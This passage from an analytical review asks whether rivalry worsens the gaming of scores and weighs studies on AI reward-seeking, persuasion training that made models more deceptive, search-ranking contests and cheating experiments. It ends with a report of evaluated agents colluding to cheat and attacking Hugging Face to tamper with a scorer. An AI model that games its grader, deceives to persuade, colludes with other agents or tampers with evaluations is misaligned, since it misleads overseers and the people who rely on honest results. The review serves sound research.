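Seeking reward may be another trait that spreads this way. Apollo Research's framework (van der Weij et al., December 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research) predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* finds something similar in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Retraining the reward model would probably not remove this trait, because a model that works out what its grader rewards can do the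 same with the next grader.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one training run of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project, and the two models differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But the failed replication makes it less likely that every such run produces a reward seeker.

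## Whether rivalry itself makes the erosion worse

Training against reward models shows that optimising a score can make it less accurate even without rivals. It is harder to test whether competition speeds up this loss of accuracy.

A fair test would hold the scoring method and the entrants' effort constant and vary only the number of rivals or the gap between the top and bottom prizes. After each round, researchers would compare the scores with an independent measure of the goal. They would have to include entrants other than the winner, because a larger field raises the winning score even if nobody adapts. In the earlier model of quality and exploit, going from ten entrants to 100 raises the winner's lead over the average by 63 per cent, and the part of that lead that comes from exploits grows by the same proportion.

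Effort is hard to hold constant because prizes are meant to change it. Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, had people solve mazes for different rewards. Participants solved the fewest mazes when pay didn't depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several graded prizes. If cheating also rises with a prize, the reason may simply be that people are trying harder at everything.

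### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social-media users, and reported that the models became more deceptive. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate, or two posts about the same news story. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each chose one of the two messages. El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay faithful to the facts it was given.

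They then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. The table shows results for the second version. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9 per cent of comparisons with the original. The last two columns show misrepresentation in the sales task and, in the other two tasks, figures that do not appear in the source.

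| Task and model | Gain over the original | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

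The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o's figures varied by more than that when it checked the original model three times, ranging from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent.

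The abstract also pairs results from different experiments. It reports the 14 per cent rise alongside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other version of the training, in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. The "gain in sales" is a larger share of a fixed total, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

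The extra deception is too rare to explain most of the gains. Llama's win rate in sales comparisons rose by about 6 points, but only 0.3 per cent more of its pitches misrepresented the product. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing, and Llama's social-media posts became more popular even though they contained fewer invented figures. Training a model to persuade seems to make some kinds of dishonesty more common, but mostly as a by-product.

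The experiment has no control that separates rivalry from plain optimisation. During training, each pitch competed only with another pitch from the same model. Developers use the same kind of comparison to build reward models, which involves no market competition. In a suitable control, the simulated customers would rate each pitch on its own, and the model would then train on the same number of high-rated pitches. If misrepresentation rose just as much, rivalry would not be the cause. The models also went through the training data only once, so the study can't show whether two competitors would push each other further over several rounds.

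### Simulated customers and automated judges

El and Zou checked part of their result with 38 people, who compared pairs of pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people and 49 products. The experiment also supports only the gain in persuasiveness. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, the 49 trained pitches would include about one misrepresentation, too few to show whether people believe them.

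The increases in dishonesty depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou first described the audience members with short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they instead used details such as age, education and income, the trained models won by similar or larger margins, but the rate of flagged messages fell in 7 of 20 comparisons, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, while disinformation in elections did not.

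The automated judge agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 examples for four of its five checks and on 16 of 20 for the fifth. Twenty examples is too small a sample for such rare behaviour. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest pitches, it would add about ten false alarms per 1,024, three times the increase measured for Llama. False alarms would cancel out if they were equally common before and after training, but a change in writing style could make them more common afterwards.

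The check for disinformation was also crude. It flagged only messages containing figures that were not in the source, even if those figures were true, and so missed false claims without numbers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more than simulated ones and punish made-up claims.

### Contests to rank first in search results

Contests in which authors revise documents to rank higher in search results come closer to real rivalry, because entrants see and respond to each other's work. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes one with 52 students over eight rounds. Five or six students competed on each of 31 search queries, such as "used car parts", with texts of up to 150 words. After each round they saw all the texts for their query in ranked order, but not the ranking formula.

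Losers gradually copied winners. Raifer and colleagues followed texts that won after losing at least four rounds in a row. The texts' features, such as the share of the query's words they contained, moved towards the winners' values, whether they started above or below. The organisers allowed students to copy passages but ranked exact duplicates last. Raifer and colleagues also prove that moving towards the last winner is a sensible strategy for authors who know only the past rankings, if they assume that each feature has a single best value.

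Over the eight rounds, the number of texts relevant to their query fell, and the ranking became worse at putting relevant texts first. The organisers caused some of this apparent erosion. From the second round, they rewarded texts for differing from a relevant example they had given everyone. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material, and the ranking was much less accurate after the second round than before.

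The organisers also made the prizes more unequal partway through. At first, the winner of each match earned two thirds of a point of exam credit and everyone else earned one third. From the fifth round, first place earned one point, second place two thirds, third place one third, and the rest nothing. In a match of five, both schemes award two points in total.

Keyword stuffing, the unnatural repetition of search terms, mostly declined to its lowest level in the fifth round, then rose until the end, even though the organisers sometimes moved stuffed texts down the ranking. The rise is consistent with steeper prizes encouraging gaming, but the prize changed in every match at once, so there was no comparison group. Raifer and colleagues suspect that students had been losing interest and that the new prize revived it, so stuffing may have increased because students were putting in more effort.

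Later contests used language models as authors. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) ran 30 rounds on each of 30 queries, with copies of one small model playing different characters, such as a student and an editor. The language models imitated winners somewhat more than people did. After seven rounds with four players, an average of 3.6 or 3.75 of the four texts were distinct, depending on the prompt, compared with 3.8 in a student contest. In a five-player contest between copies of Google's Gemma 2, only about half the texts remained distinct.

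The quality of the winning texts showed no clear trend with four players and fell marginally with five. Some of these contests used the same model, ranking formula and prompt, and differed only in the extra player and its character, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of another rival. However, Mordo and colleagues did not test whether the trends differed, and one extra player is a small change.

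Copying winners did not necessarily lower quality. When Mordo and colleagues told the models not to copy, the winning texts were worse and less relevant in most rounds, perhaps because the top-ranked texts they would have copied were usually relevant. Rivals who copy winners spread whatever the score rewards, whether that is real improvement or an exploit. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) showed in *Driving the Herd* that a search engine can use this tendency to steer authors towards a chosen topic or length.

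Training can matter as well as rivalry. *RLRF* (2025) reports that language-model authors trained by reinforcement learning on a ranker's feedback outperformed those that were only prompted. A test of rivalry between language models would therefore have to keep their training the same.

### Experiments on cheating

Economists have come closest to separating the effect of rivalry from that of reward. In an online experiment, Dato, Feess and Nieken (*Lying in Competitive Environments*, 2022) asked people to roll a die in private and report "high" for a 5 or 6 and "low" for anything else. Participants received a bonus of either £0.20 or £1.20, and in all three groups reporting "high" raised the chance of the larger bonus by 50 percentage points. In one group, this gain came at the expense of a rival who was also reporting a roll. In another, people played alone, and in the third, the gain came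 at the expense of a bystander who did nothing.

Honest participants would report "high" a third of the time. The last column of the table shows an estimate, based on that rate, of how many people who rolled low lied about it.

| Condition | Reported "high" | Estimated share of low rollers who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Contest with a rival | 57.4% | 36% |
| Alone | 53.9% | 31% |
| Bystander loses | 49.6% | 24% |

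The difference between the contest and playing alone was not statistically significant. Dato and colleagues conclude that a desire to win increases lying, while reluctance to harm someone else reduces it, so the two roughly cancel out. The evidence for a desire to win comes from comparing the contest with the bystander condition, but that difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.073). The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 11 points, so it was too small to rule out a modest effect of rivalry.

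In a much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment, then ran them all with a total of 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.09 standard deviations, about half of what researchers usually call a small effect. The true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those effects follow a normal curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 per cent of designs. Only 23 of the 45 experiments measured cheating or deception. In many, the competition also added a prize, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry either.

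There is better evidence that steeper prizes increase misconduct. Dato and colleagues cite experiments in which sabotage and lying rose with the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. But a larger gap also makes a successful lie more profitable, and that could tempt even someone with no rivals. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared three ways of paying people to make words from jumbled letters. People overstated their results most when they were paid for reaching a target, and significantly less when they competed in a tournament or earned a fixed amount per word.

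The effect of the number of rivals is harder to assess because the studies that Dato and colleagues review, which used contests of two, four and six people, also differed in their tasks and prizes. More competition may not always mean more cheating, since *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* cites an experiment in which medium-intensity competition produced the most unethical behaviour.

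Some experiments with language models include a condition without competition. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models exaggerated their merits and became aggressive mainly when a prompt told them they were competing. The pattern was similar with four and ten debaters. The prompt may have worked as an instruction to act competitively, so this is weak evidence about rivalry itself. *MemeEconomy* (2026) found that models' ethical failures were sometimes worse in a tournament than when the models acted alone, but the models that behaved safely won.

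No published experiment appears to have varied only the number of rivals, or only how steeply prizes rise with rank, and then tracked a score's accuracy over several rounds. The argument that rivalry makes the erosion worse therefore rests mostly on how contests work. Rivals can copy each other's exploits, prizes for rank can reward distorted forecasts, and teams on Kaggle have little choice but to use a leak once it is public.

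### Agents that cooperated

Entrants can also undermine a score by helping each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation shared information to help each other cheat. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents ended their own attempts early to gather information for the others, which an entrant trying to come first would have no reason to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, an independent evaluator, and the safety organisation Redwood Research.
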